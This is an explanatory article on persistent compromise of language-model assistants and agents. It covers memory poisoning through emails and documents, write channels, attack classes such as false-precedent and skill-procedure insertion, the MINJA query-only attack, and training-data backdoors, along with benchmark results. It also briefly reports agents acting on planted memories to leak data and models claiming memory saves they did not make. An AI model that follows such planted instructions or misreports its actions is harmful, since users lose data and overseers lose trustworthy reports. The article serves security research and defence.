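# Persistent backdoors and long-lived compromise of language model applications

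## What is a persistent compromise, and where in an application can it live?

A persistent compromise of a language model application is a change in its behaviour that an outsider causes with malicious text and that lasts after the text is gone. The application might be a chat assistant, a coding tool or an automated office helper. The change lasts because the application or its model has kept a line in memory, a file that it will read again, or a pattern learned in training. The effects of ordinary attacks on chatbots end with the conversation.

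### The parts of the application

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text, repeating this until it has produced an answer. Training on large collections of text sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model carries nothing over from one request to the next. The application has to supply everything the model should take into account each time as part of the *context*, which is all the text the model processes at one moment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A *session* is one bounded conversation or task run, and the application discards the context when the session ends.

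Most current assistants have more parts than this. *Tools* are functions that the model can call, for example to read a mailbox or send a message. An *agent* is an application in which the model chooses which tools to call, and in what order, to finish a task. *Memory* is a store in which the application keeps notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or the outcome of an earlier job. *Retrieval* searches such a store, or a collection of documents, and copies items that seem relevant to the request into the context.

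A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and has no dependable way to tell them apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Attackers exploit this through *indirect prompt injection*. They hide instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

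### One email, with and without memory

In one example, an assistant handles a small firm's mail and invoices. An email from outside the firm contains a false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices copied to a certain address, and the attacker owns that address. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for such attacks.

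Without memory, the email can affect the assistant only while it is in the context. If the assistant sends an invoice in that session, it may also send a copy to the attacker, exposing one invoice at most. After the session ends, the attacker has to get the instruction into the context again to obtain a second invoice.

*Memory poisoning* means causing an assistant to store false or malicious content that it later treats as its own knowledge. For example, an assistant that reads an attacker's email may save a note that the user prefers to have invoices copied to the attacker's address. When the user asks for an invoice to go out a week later, the application puts the note into the new context, where it looks like the assistant's own record of what the user wants. The attacker has done nothing in the meantime, and the user may have deleted the email. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted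 Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the basic difference from one-off injection is that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, while one-off injection needs the malicious text to be in the context every time.

Losing every later invoice is the worst case. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with attack text they had not refined for the purpose, and saw the attacker's objective in roughly 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Even at those rates, losses add up when an assistant sends invoices every day.

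### Three places where the influence can survive

**Assistant memory** is the most direct of them. Dash and colleagues divide it by content into facts about the user or the environment, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and reusable procedures. The invoice note is one of the facts. A poisoned procedure can do more damage, since the agent loads it as steps to carry out. The attacker usually has no access to the memory store and relies on the assistant to write to it during its normal work. Consumer products offer the necessary connections. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on.

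**Other persistent state** covers everything else that an application keeps between sessions and can read again, including working files, databases, document indexes and "skills" (saved instructions for a type of task). The mailbox in the invoice example belongs here too, if the assistant searches old mail. For coding agents, it also includes configuration files and hooks (small scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work). OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from a non-profit body for software security, describes a case in which one approved software installation altered such files and then influenced the agent across sessions, projects and reboots. Some of this state is shared between users. Files in a shared ChatGPT project, for example, remain until someone deletes the file or the project, or a workspace's retention policy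 removes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

**The weights** can carry an attacker's influence without any stored note. Someone who can place examples in a model's training data may be able to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. In the invoice example, the model would send copies of invoices to the attacker whenever a certain supplier's name came up, though no memory or file would contain the instruction. Training data can include users' own conversations. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not do so for business accounts. A chat could therefore conceivably affect the weights, but that is far from showing that anyone could plant a working backdoor this way. Research on memory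 attacks tends not to cover this route, and *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, explicitly excludes it.

| | Who can write to it | Whom it can reach | What a restart removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant memory | The user and the assistant; an attacker indirectly, through content that the assistant reads | Usually one user, or several where they share a store | The context only; the note comes back in a later session |
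| Other persistent state | The user, the assistant, installed software, and anyone with access to a shared folder, code repository or index | One user, or everyone who works with the shared material | The context and running programs; the files stay |
| Weights | Whoever supplies training data, or trains or distributes the model | Everyone who uses that model, in any application where the trigger occurs | The context only; the application loads the same weights again |

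Starting a new chat, which most users would try first, therefore has no effect on any of the three. Deleting the old chat may not help either. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from conversations, so a memory can remain after the chat that produced it is deleted. OpenAI advises users who want to remove information to delete both the chat and the memory.

### From injection to activation

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide an attack that crosses sessions into four stages.

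1. *Injection*: the hostile content enters through an ordinary interface. The assistant opens the email.
2. *Persistence*: something derived from the content stays in storage after the session ends. The assistant saves the note about invoices. The wording may change completely, as long as the influence survives.
3. *Incorporation*: the stored item enters the context of a later session. The user asks for an invoice, and the application supplies the note.
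4. *Activation*: the model's output or actions shift towards the attacker's aim. A copy goes to the outside address.

Stored poison has no effect on behaviour by itself, and the notation of Xie and colleagues reflects this. They write the context as C = A(I, H, p, q), where I is the developer's instructions, H is the session history, p is the part of the persistent state P that the application has accessed at that step, q is the current input, and A is the method the application uses to assemble them. Poison in P is dormant if it never enters p.

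How easily stored content reaches the model's context depends on the application's design. Some applications load part of their stored state into every session. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when a session starts, according to Dash and colleagues. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on an agent that resembles OpenClaw. Stored content that the agent always loaded reached the later context every time, while content that depended on a search did so in about half of cases.

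The attack can fail at each stage for a different reason. In the same tests, the model explicitly refused in 71% of failed writes. When poison was stored but did not reach the later context, the agent had not run a search in 79% of cases. When poison reached the context but had no effect, the most common explanation (53%) was that the agent kept to its existing decision criteria. A developer who knows only that an attack failed cannot tell which of these protected the user, or whether a small change to the memory design would remove the protection.

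Other papers divide the sequence differently. *MemPoison* uses write, retain, retrieve and trigger, which correspond closely to the four stages above. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has six phases, including one for sharing and propagation and one for forgetting and rollback. Including propagation is useful because the process can loop. An assistant that has just copied an invoice to the attacker may record this as a normal completed task, and that record is a second poisoned memory. Yang and colleagues found such secondary records in all five memory systems they tested. Deleting the original note would not remove them.

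### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets a script into a web page, and the browser of anyone who visits the page runs it. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes stored XSS, in which the application saves the dangerous data in a database, a forum or a log and later includes it in a page. PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)*, a reference page from a maker of security-testing software, gives the example of an attack that arrives by email, in a message that a webmail application displays. Xie and colleagues took stored XSS as their model. In both kinds of attack, the harm comes some time after the attacker acts, and the payload stays in a store that the application trusts until then.

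The analogy with XSS does not extend to the remedy. A browser follows a formal grammar, so a web application can encode stored text so that "<" appears on the page as a character and cannot open a script. MITRE calls proper encoding, escaping and quoting the most effective solution. Nothing equivalent exists for a language model. David C points out that the established fixes for XSS and its relatives enforce a separation between data and instructions, which a model lacks because it only predicts the next token. No encoding of the invoice note would let the model use it as information while making it impossible for the model to follow it as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and recommends designs that limit the damage.

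A poisoned memory can still work after being summarized and paraphrased, whereas a stored script has to reach the browser as valid code. The memory doesn't need to contain a command. Dash and colleagues use the term *weak-signal attack* for poison that reads as an ordinary fact or past experience, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Poisoned memory is less reliable, though, because a model often ignores what is in its context, while a browser runs a valid script whenever it loads the page.

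### How researchers count success

Because the attack has stages, a single success figure hides a good deal. Four rates describe the sequence:

- The *write rate* is the share of attempts in which the application stores the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it.
- The *retrieval rate* is the share of later sessions in which stored poison comes back into the context.
- The *use rate* is the share of sessions with the poison in context in which the model acts as the attacker intended.
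- The *end-to-end rate* is the share of all attempts that pass every stage and change behaviour in a later session.

If each attempt has one follow-up session, the arithmetic is simple. Let N be the number of attempts, N_W the successful writes, N_I the cases among them in which the poison reached the later context, and N_A the cases in which it then changed behaviour. The end-to-end rate is

N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I).

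Xie and colleagues report all the terms. On their e-commerce tasks, GLM-5.1 stored the content in only 37.0% of attempts (its write rate), but 93.3% of the stored items were retrieved and the model acted on all of those, for an end-to-end rate of about 35%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a write rate of 96.3% but a lower end-to-end rate of 28.4%, because it acted on only 39.6% of the retrieved items. The formula holds for a single set of attempts, but not exactly for averages over several models.

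Results are hard to compare across papers because the same label can refer to different measures. In MPBench, Dash and colleagues call the write rate the "attack success rate". Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of successful writes after which the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session reflected the poison, so it combines retrieval and use. In MemoryDojo, "retrieval success rate" is the share of all later sessions in which poison was among the retrieved items, whatever the model did next. Those sessions include ones from runs where the application had stored nothing. *MemSecBench* (2026) uses another set of names.

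| Work | Name for the write rate | Names for what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Write success (WSR) | Incorporation (IR), out of successful writes; activation (AR), out of incorporations; end-to-end attack success, out of all attempts |
| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | Attack success rate | Retrieval success rate: changed behaviour, out of successful writes |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | Insertion success rate | Retrieval success rate: poison among the retrieved items, out of all later sessions; task-level behavioural reach: attacker's objective achieved, out of all later sessions |
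| *MemSecBench* | Memory poisoning success rate | Memory exploitation success rate: poison recalled, adopted and acted on, out of successful writes; end-to-end attack success rate, out of all cases |

Attack success rate (ASR) is the least reliable term. MemoryDojo measures it in the session where the assistant first encounters the poisoned content, so it doesn't measure persistence. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses it for a drop in task performance in its main experiments and for the write rate in a comparison with MPBench. Even write rates are not directly comparable, because MemoryDojo counts a stored fragment of the attacker's message as a success, while MPBench requires an entry with the same meaning.

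The rate of successful writes can be much higher than the rate at which those writes affect a later session. MPBench reports a 67.89% attack success rate for one class of attack on OpenClaw, in which the hidden instruction is triggered by an ordinary affirmative reply from the user. Only 13.79% of those writes affected the follow-up session. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end rate of about 9%.

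## How does text from outside get written into an assistant's memory?

Dash and colleagues model a memory system as a store S, a write function W that turns the current context into a change to S, and a retrieval function R that selects entries from S for a later request. Someone who emails the user can directly influence only the context, so whether the email changes S depends on W.

Dash and colleagues found that agents write to memory through four *write channels*. They distinguish the channels by the event that triggers a write and by the "write authority", meaning whatever determines the text that gets stored.

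### The four write channels

The simplest way to write text into an assistant's memory is to tell it explicitly to remember something. For example, a user asks the assistant to note that invoices go out on Fridays, and the assistant stores that. The instruction triggers the write and determines its content, because the agent saves the specified text without further reasoning. An instruction in an email can have the same effect if the model mistakes it for a request from the user. In the Hermes agent, the model writes to memory through a tool call. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for Hermes's memory, warns that smaller models often report a save without making the call, so a chat reply is weak evidence of what the store contains.

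In the other three channels, the model decides what to store. In one of them, a standing policy, the developer puts a rule about memory into the system prompt, such as to keep relevant or insightful information, and the model applies it to whatever it reads during a task. Any incoming content can trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the rule. Hermes relies heavily on this channel. Nous Research says the agent saves information without being asked, including preferences, facts about the computing environment, corrections, project conventions and completed work. A background review of the conversation can add more memories after a turn. By default, none of these writes needs the user's approval.

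Text can also enter memory through *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a summary, if the application stores that summary. Compaction runs automatically when the context reaches a size limit or the session ends. The summary's content depends on the compaction prompt and on how the model summarizes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when a session approaches the limit, the application can first run a silent turn in which the model writes lasting information to a file so that compaction doesn't erase it. An email that the assistant read earlier in the session may still be in the context then, next to the user's own messages.

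In the remaining channel, the agent turns a finished task into a skill for similar work later. It writes the skill after finding a new workflow, recovering from an error, being corrected by the user, or finishing successfully, and it saves the steps it judges reusable. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes skills as documents that the agent loads when it needs them and can also modify or delete. A mirrored copy of *Skills System* lists successfully completing a task with five or more tool calls as one occasion for creating a skill. Hermes often offers to save the approach before doing so, and Nous Research's *work with skills* advises users to accept. A user who accepts knows that the task succeeded, but may not have looked at every step.

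Some features are hard to assign to a single channel. When a user asks the agent to make a skill from its work, Dash and colleagues count this as an explicit instruction, because the request starts the write. Hermes also has a command that lets a user point the agent at an online documentation page and have it write a skill from it. The user starts that write, but the page's author supplies much of the content.

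### Nine vulnerabilities in three layers

Dash and colleagues trace the weakness of these channels to nine vulnerabilities, of which two are in the model, two in the wording of prompts and five in the agent's architecture.

| Layer | Vulnerability | Channels it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No reliable boundary between instructions and data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Unreliable attribution of content to its source | Standing policy, compaction |
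| Prompt | A vague rule about what to store | Standing policy |
| Prompt | A compaction prompt that does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| Architecture | No check between the decision to write and the store | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | One context shared by all sources | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | A compaction threshold that outside content can help to reach | Compaction |
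| Architecture | No validation of new skills | Finished task to skill |
| Architecture | Self-improvement that reinforces a poisoned skill | Finished task to skill |

The two weaknesses in the model explain how an assistant can store an outsider's words as if they were the user's. A heading in the context may identify the next lines as an email, but the heading is only more text, and nothing forces the model to keep track of it. To write a note, the model has to work out who claimed what from a single sequence of tokens. Dash and colleagues argue that it cannot do this reliably, because attribution is implicit and has no causal grounding in the model's reasoning. Current systems also have no robust way to track where the resulting note came from, so a later session cannot recover its source from the store.

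A model can misattribute an outsider's claim without obeying the outsider. Even if it ignored every command in an email, it could still save a false claim from the email as fact, and a vague write policy makes this easy. A policy such as "Save relevant information" selects text by its subject, so it doesn't exclude claims by strangers or claims that would be dangerous to act on. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network administration document presents re-entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure. This is relevant to anyone who uses the network, and the agent stores it as network policy. The researchers found similarly vague criteria in the system prompt of a 2026 OpenClaw release.

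Outside content counts towards the size limit that triggers compaction, so an attacker can supply enough text to reach that limit while the malicious part is still in the context. The summary may then carry the attacker's false claim into memory along with accurate information from the same session.

According to its developer, Nous Research, the Hermes agent now scans new memory entries for patterns of prompt injection and credential theft and for invisible characters, and blocks those that match. Dash and colleagues say that agents typically store whatever the model decides to write without any check, which is too strong for Hermes as documented. Weak-signal poison would probably still pass the scan. Nous Research also documents security scans of skills that a user installs from its hub or that come with a code repository. Users can require approval for skills that the agent writes, but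 this setting is off by default.

A poisoned skill may become more deeply embedded with use. Each time it runs without an error, the agent treats all the skill's steps as validated, including the attacker's, and bases the next revision on them. Later steps may come to depend on the malicious one. This argument is based on the design of Hermes. The benchmark that Dash and colleagues built does not test it, because the benchmark checks only one follow-up session and does not follow a skill through repeated revisions.

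### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues describe three classes of *strong-signal* attack, which contain patterns that a classifier could find in the raw text, such as a command to remember something, and three classes of *weak-signal* attack, which lack such patterns.

Explicit command insertion places an instruction to store something in a web page, document or email. Conditional command insertion delays the instruction until the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply to a question from the agent. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim several times, often in different words, because models summarizing long texts tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. All three count as strong-signal attacks, but the label is approximate because some compaction templates blend the claim into the normal prose of each part of a document.

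In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker presents a false fact or preference that fits the agent's rule about what to store, without telling the agent to store it. The invoice statement could take this form. In false precedent insertion, the attacker writes a fake record of a task that the agent completed successfully, including a description, the approach and the outcome. If the record shows the agent fetching a configuration file from the attacker's server, the agent may do the same the next time it gets a similar task. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker adds a malicious step to a real task, so that the agent includes the step when it writes a skill.

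### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues tested these attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes with their benchmark, MPBench. Its 3,240 attack cases include 240 for skill-procedure insertion, which applies only to Hermes, and 600 for each of the other classes. It also has 2,997 harmless cases for measuring detectors' false alarms. The tasks involve files, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. The researchers generated the cases with Llama 3.1 70B from fixed templates and checked samples by hand. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with their default system prompts and memory settings.

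In each case, the agent receives a task and material that contains the attacker's text. After the session, a language model judge compares the memory store with the entry the attacker wanted. If the write succeeded, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the poisoned entry. The researchers compared a sample of the judge's decisions with human annotations and report agreement. In the table below, the follow-up rate is the share of successful writes that affected the second session.

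| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: follow-up rate | Hermes: write rate | Hermes: follow-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
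| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The average write rate on Hermes is almost twice that on OpenClaw. Since both agents used the same model, the cause must lie in the software and prompts around it. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to memory policy, as Hermes has a more permissive rule than OpenClaw about what to keep and writes to memory more often.

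The results by class fit this explanation. The gap between the two agents is only about 8 percentage points for conditional commands, where an instruction tells the agent to write to memory, but 56 points for policy-conformant facts, where the write depends entirely on the model's criteria for what to keep. Weak-signal attacks averaged about 20% on OpenClaw, against 44% for strong-signal ones, while on Hermes the averages were 65% and 68%. But the agents differ in many ways, and the paper doesn't test either agent with the other's policy, so the size of the policy's effect is unknown.

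The second part of the explanation is less certain. Dash and colleagues write that Hermes has a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which malicious input easily reaches. According to Nous Research's documentation, 2,200 characters is the maximum size of the main memory file, and the agent does not compact that file automatically. A write that would exceed the limit produces an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove entries before it tries again. Dash and colleagues may be referring to this step, or the design may have changed since their tests.

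Follow-up rates differ even more, because Hermes loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw depends largely on a search. But according to the *Memory* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the agent also reads today's and yesterday's daily logs at the start of a session. Poisoned text in a recent log could then return without a search, so the follow-up rate may depend on which file the agent wrote to and how soon the next session came.

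Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. This eightfold difference is much larger than the difference in write rates. The ranking of attacks also changes. On OpenClaw, conditional commands had nearly four times the write rate of explicit ones, but their end-to-end rates are close, at roughly 9% and 8%.

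These figures come from a single model, and others may behave differently. The malicious text was also delivered in a partly artificial way. For email, Slack and web browsing, the agent received the content as a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat the block as untrusted external data, rather than opening a message or page with a tool. This warning could make the model more careful than it would be in ordinary use. But the attacker's text always reached the context, whereas a real agent might never open the page, so the net effect on the rates is unclear.

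### When the attacker is another user

MPBench assumes an attacker who cannot send messages as a user, and it excludes memory that several users share. Some agents do share memory, so that each user benefits from earlier work for others. For example, an agent for health records can answer a clinician's question by writing code to search a database, and it does this better if it can consult colleagues' similar questions and the solutions to them. Anyone with an account can then add examples that the agent uses for everyone else.

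*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes an attack on this design called MINJA. The attacker can only ask questions and read the answers. They might aim to make the assistant answer any question about patient A as if it were about patient B, which could lead to a wrong prescription.

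The agent would not normally answer a question about A with B's data, so the attacker has to supply a reason. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and appends an *indication prompt*, a passage that falsely explains why the data must come from B's record. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning and looks up B. The application stores the question and the reasoning as an example. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the passage, and the agent imitates its earlier answers. Eventually, a question about A produces the false reasoning without the passage.

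In the paper's notation, an ordinary record is a pair (q, R_q), a question and the reasoning for it. The attack aims to store

(a_v, [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]),

where a_v is a harmless-looking question about the victim v, b_{v,t} is the *bridging step* that leads from v to the target t, and R_{a_t} is the reasoning for the same question about t. The shortening is essential because the agent retrieves records whose questions resemble the new one. A record that still contained the false explanation in its question would be a poorer match for what a clinician is likely to ask.

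Dong and colleagues tested a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each setting had nine pairs of victim and target. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions about the victim. On average, the agents produced the intended reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions (injection success), and 76.8% of the new questions led to the malicious reasoning (attack success).

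MINJA is usually summarized as having an injection rate above 95% and an attack success rate above 70%. Those figures are accurate as averages, but attack success varied widely. It was 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o and 57.0% for patient identities in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Three of the six combinations of agent, data and model were below 70%.

The memory stores in these experiments were also small. The health-record agent started with four harmless records, and the other two started with none. Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless questions for three of the pairs. On MIMIC-III, a medical database, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number rose from 25 to 100. They suggest that the malicious records are harder to retrieve there because the dataset's questions are short and similar across patients. The same change had little effect on the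 shopping agent, where attack success stayed above 96%, or on eICU, a second medical database, where it stayed above 80%.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued that the earlier tests were idealized, since an agent in use at a hospital would already hold many legitimate records. They attacked a health-record agent first when its memory was empty and then when it held six records, two of which were correct answers to other questions about the victim. In further tests, they doubled the attack prompts from two to four and had the agent retrieve more records for each question. The table gives the attack success rate.

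| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six existing records, 3 retrieved | Six existing records, 5 retrieved | Six existing records, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% | 13.33% | 27.27% |

Six records were enough to defeat most attacks, and the extra attack prompts made no significant difference. The attack worked again when more records were retrieved. Sunil and colleagues explain both results by the limited number of places in the context. When only three examples fit, correct records about the victim tend to displace the poisoned ones, but when ten fit, poisoned records are included too.

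However, the study used only one pair of patients and one test question, with 50 wordings of the attack. Some percentages, such as 6.67%, do not correspond to a whole number out of 50, so the number of trials behind each figure is uncertain. The injection success rate is also hard to interpret. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell to about 27% once the memory held other records, which the paper attributes to the poison not being among the retrieved examples. For Llama, it stayed near 100%, but there the paper treats it as a measure of whether the agent accepted the poison in the first place.

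The agent in this study also chose its examples by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favours questions with nearly identical spelling. Dong and colleagues mainly used text embeddings, numerical representations that place passages of similar meaning close together, and their attack worked consistently with six embedding models. They also had more attack questions to fill the memory with. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. MINJA works well when poisoned records outnumber or outrank the legitimate records that resemble the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder against the millions of records in a real health system. But the agent picks only the few closest matches, so a million records about other patients would protect a victim only if some were close enough to the victim's question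 to be picked instead of the poisoned ones.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, mixes up the studies. It attributes MINJA's success rates to tests on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models that Sunil and colleagues used.

The number of products open to this kind of attack depends on how many share memory between users. Dong and colleagues consider the design common and cite several agent frameworks. Their consumer example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is weak because the setting concerns the use of conversations for training and does not let one user's assistant read another user's memories. Where each user has a separate store, they suggest that an attacker could hijack an account, which is much harder than asking questions. Separate stores would therefore block most ordinary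 users from mounting the attack. They would not stop the email about invoices, because there the victim's own assistant writes the false note into the victim's memory.

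## Do poisoned memories change what the assistant does in later sessions?

Most of the tests described so far end when the memory is written or after one follow-up session. The damage from a stored memory depends on what the assistant does later, when the user asks for something new and the malicious text is no longer present. In controlled tests, poisoned memories often change the assistant's behaviour, mainly when the later request concerns the same subject as the memory. How often this happens also depends on the memory system and how much it already stores.

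### A false memory from a shared document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called *sleeper memory poisoning*. The attacker controls only outside material that the user gives the assistant, such as a document, a web page or a code repository. The attacker tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store and takes no part in later sessions.

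The researchers built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 cases the memory concerned conversation, such as a political belief or a preference for a brand. In the other 200 it concerned an agent's actions, such as running code or sending data.

The experiments tested six models with two memory designs. In the *tool-based* design, the model that responds to the user also writes the memories, by calling a tool. In the *external-manager* design, a separate model processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to store, as in Mem0, an open-source memory system. A write counted as successful only if a judge model rated the stored memory as having the meaning the attacker wanted.

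The attack used a template that accepts any false memory. One language model proposed versions of the template, and another explained why they failed. The researchers kept the version that worked best on assistants they had not used in the search. The table gives the write rates.

| Model | Conversation memories, tool-based | Conversation memories, external manager | Action memories, tool-based | Action memories, external manager |
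|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek's 96.2% is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 82.2% for the same setting.

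The researchers also tried a simpler attack from earlier work, which hides the false memory in a made-up user review. With the tool-based design, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored the conversation memories in only 3.0% and 4.2% of these attempts, while the template succeeded on them more than 99% of the time. A developer who tested only the simpler attack would have wrongly concluded that both models were almost immune.

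Write rates are lower with an external manager because the attack has to work on two models. The assistant has to include the false claim in its reply, and the manager then has to select it for storage. The choice of manager alone changed the overall write rate by a factor of 2.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best. When it wrote nothing to memory under the tool-based design, it explicitly refused the hidden request in 42% of conversation cases and 61% of action cases. The other models usually answered the user's question without mentioning the hidden text. Some of the difference between models comes from the software around them, so each figure describes a model in a particular application. GPT-5.5's write rate, for example, dropped when the researchers ran it with prompts and document handling modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

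Pulipaka and colleagues then took some attacks that had worked in their own tests and checked them by hand on the products' public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 stored it in 22 of 25. These checks confirm that such attacks carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. Claude's rate was far lower in the main tests, where it stored only 6.5% of the action memories. The checks also covered only whether the memory was stored, not how the products would behave in later sessions.

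### Related and unrelated requests

To test later sessions, the researchers put 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind, into stores alongside harmless ones. They did this for every model, whether or not it would have stored the memory itself, because Claude had so few successful writes that there would otherwise have been almost no data for it. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. The conversation tests lasted three to six turns, and the agent tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

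In the main tests, an external manager selected the memories for each session. It retrieved the poisoned memory in 90% to 98% of sessions with a related request. With an unrelated request, the rate fell to 3% to 8% for conversations and 13% to 18% for agent tasks. The use rate in the next table counts only sessions with the poisoned memory already in context.

| Model | Conversation, related | Conversation, unrelated | Agent task, related | Agent task, unrelated |
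|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of 60% to 89% for related agent tasks. The tables show that this is the rate at which memories are used, although the introduction describes it as the retrieval rate. Retrieval for these tasks was higher, at 94% to 98%.

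Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the effect of relevance to what they call *contextual assimilation*. A false memory that fits the task looks like the preferences, constraints and working habits that a personal assistant is supposed to consider, so the model can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked. The model can more easily leave out a memory that is unrelated to the task.

A model that rarely stores poisoned memories may still act on them. Claude had a higher use rate in related conversations than either GPT model, although both GPT models had far higher write rates. Memories meant to make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in context, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind of action memory. For related and unrelated tasks combined, the rate ranged from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini. Refusing to write false memories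 is therefore little help if one is already in the store, for instance because a different model wrote it.

Some ways of searching memory can also bring poisoned memories into many sessions where they are irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a text-embedding search that always returned a fixed number of the closest matches from stores of 40 to 60 memories. Poisoned action memories came back in at least 98% of unrelated agent sessions, even when the search returned only five items. For unrelated conversations, the rate was 34% to 44% with fifteen items and 3% to 6% with five. The researchers suggest that action memories rank highly whatever the task because they resemble agent requests in general. The external manager rejected most of these memories because it judged whether each one was useful for the request.

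### Working out an end-to-end rate

The three stage rates can be multiplied to estimate how often the whole attack succeeds. For action memories, with an external manager handling both writing and retrieval and a related request in the later session, the estimates for the most and least resistant models are:

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1%

DeepSeek V4-Pro: 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.627, or 62.7%

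The estimate for DeepSeek is about twenty times that for Claude, mostly because DeepSeek's write rate is 15 times as high, while its use rate is only a third higher.

Multiplying the write, retrieval and use rates gives an exact result when each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. Here the retrieval and use rates come from a separate experiment that included memories the model would have refused to store. Multiplying the three rates therefore assumes that the memories a model stores are typical of the whole set. They may not be, because a false memory that seems innocent enough to store may also be more likely to be acted on, which would make the product too low. The write rate also covers all 200 action cases, whereas the other two rates cover only the 100 with a related request.

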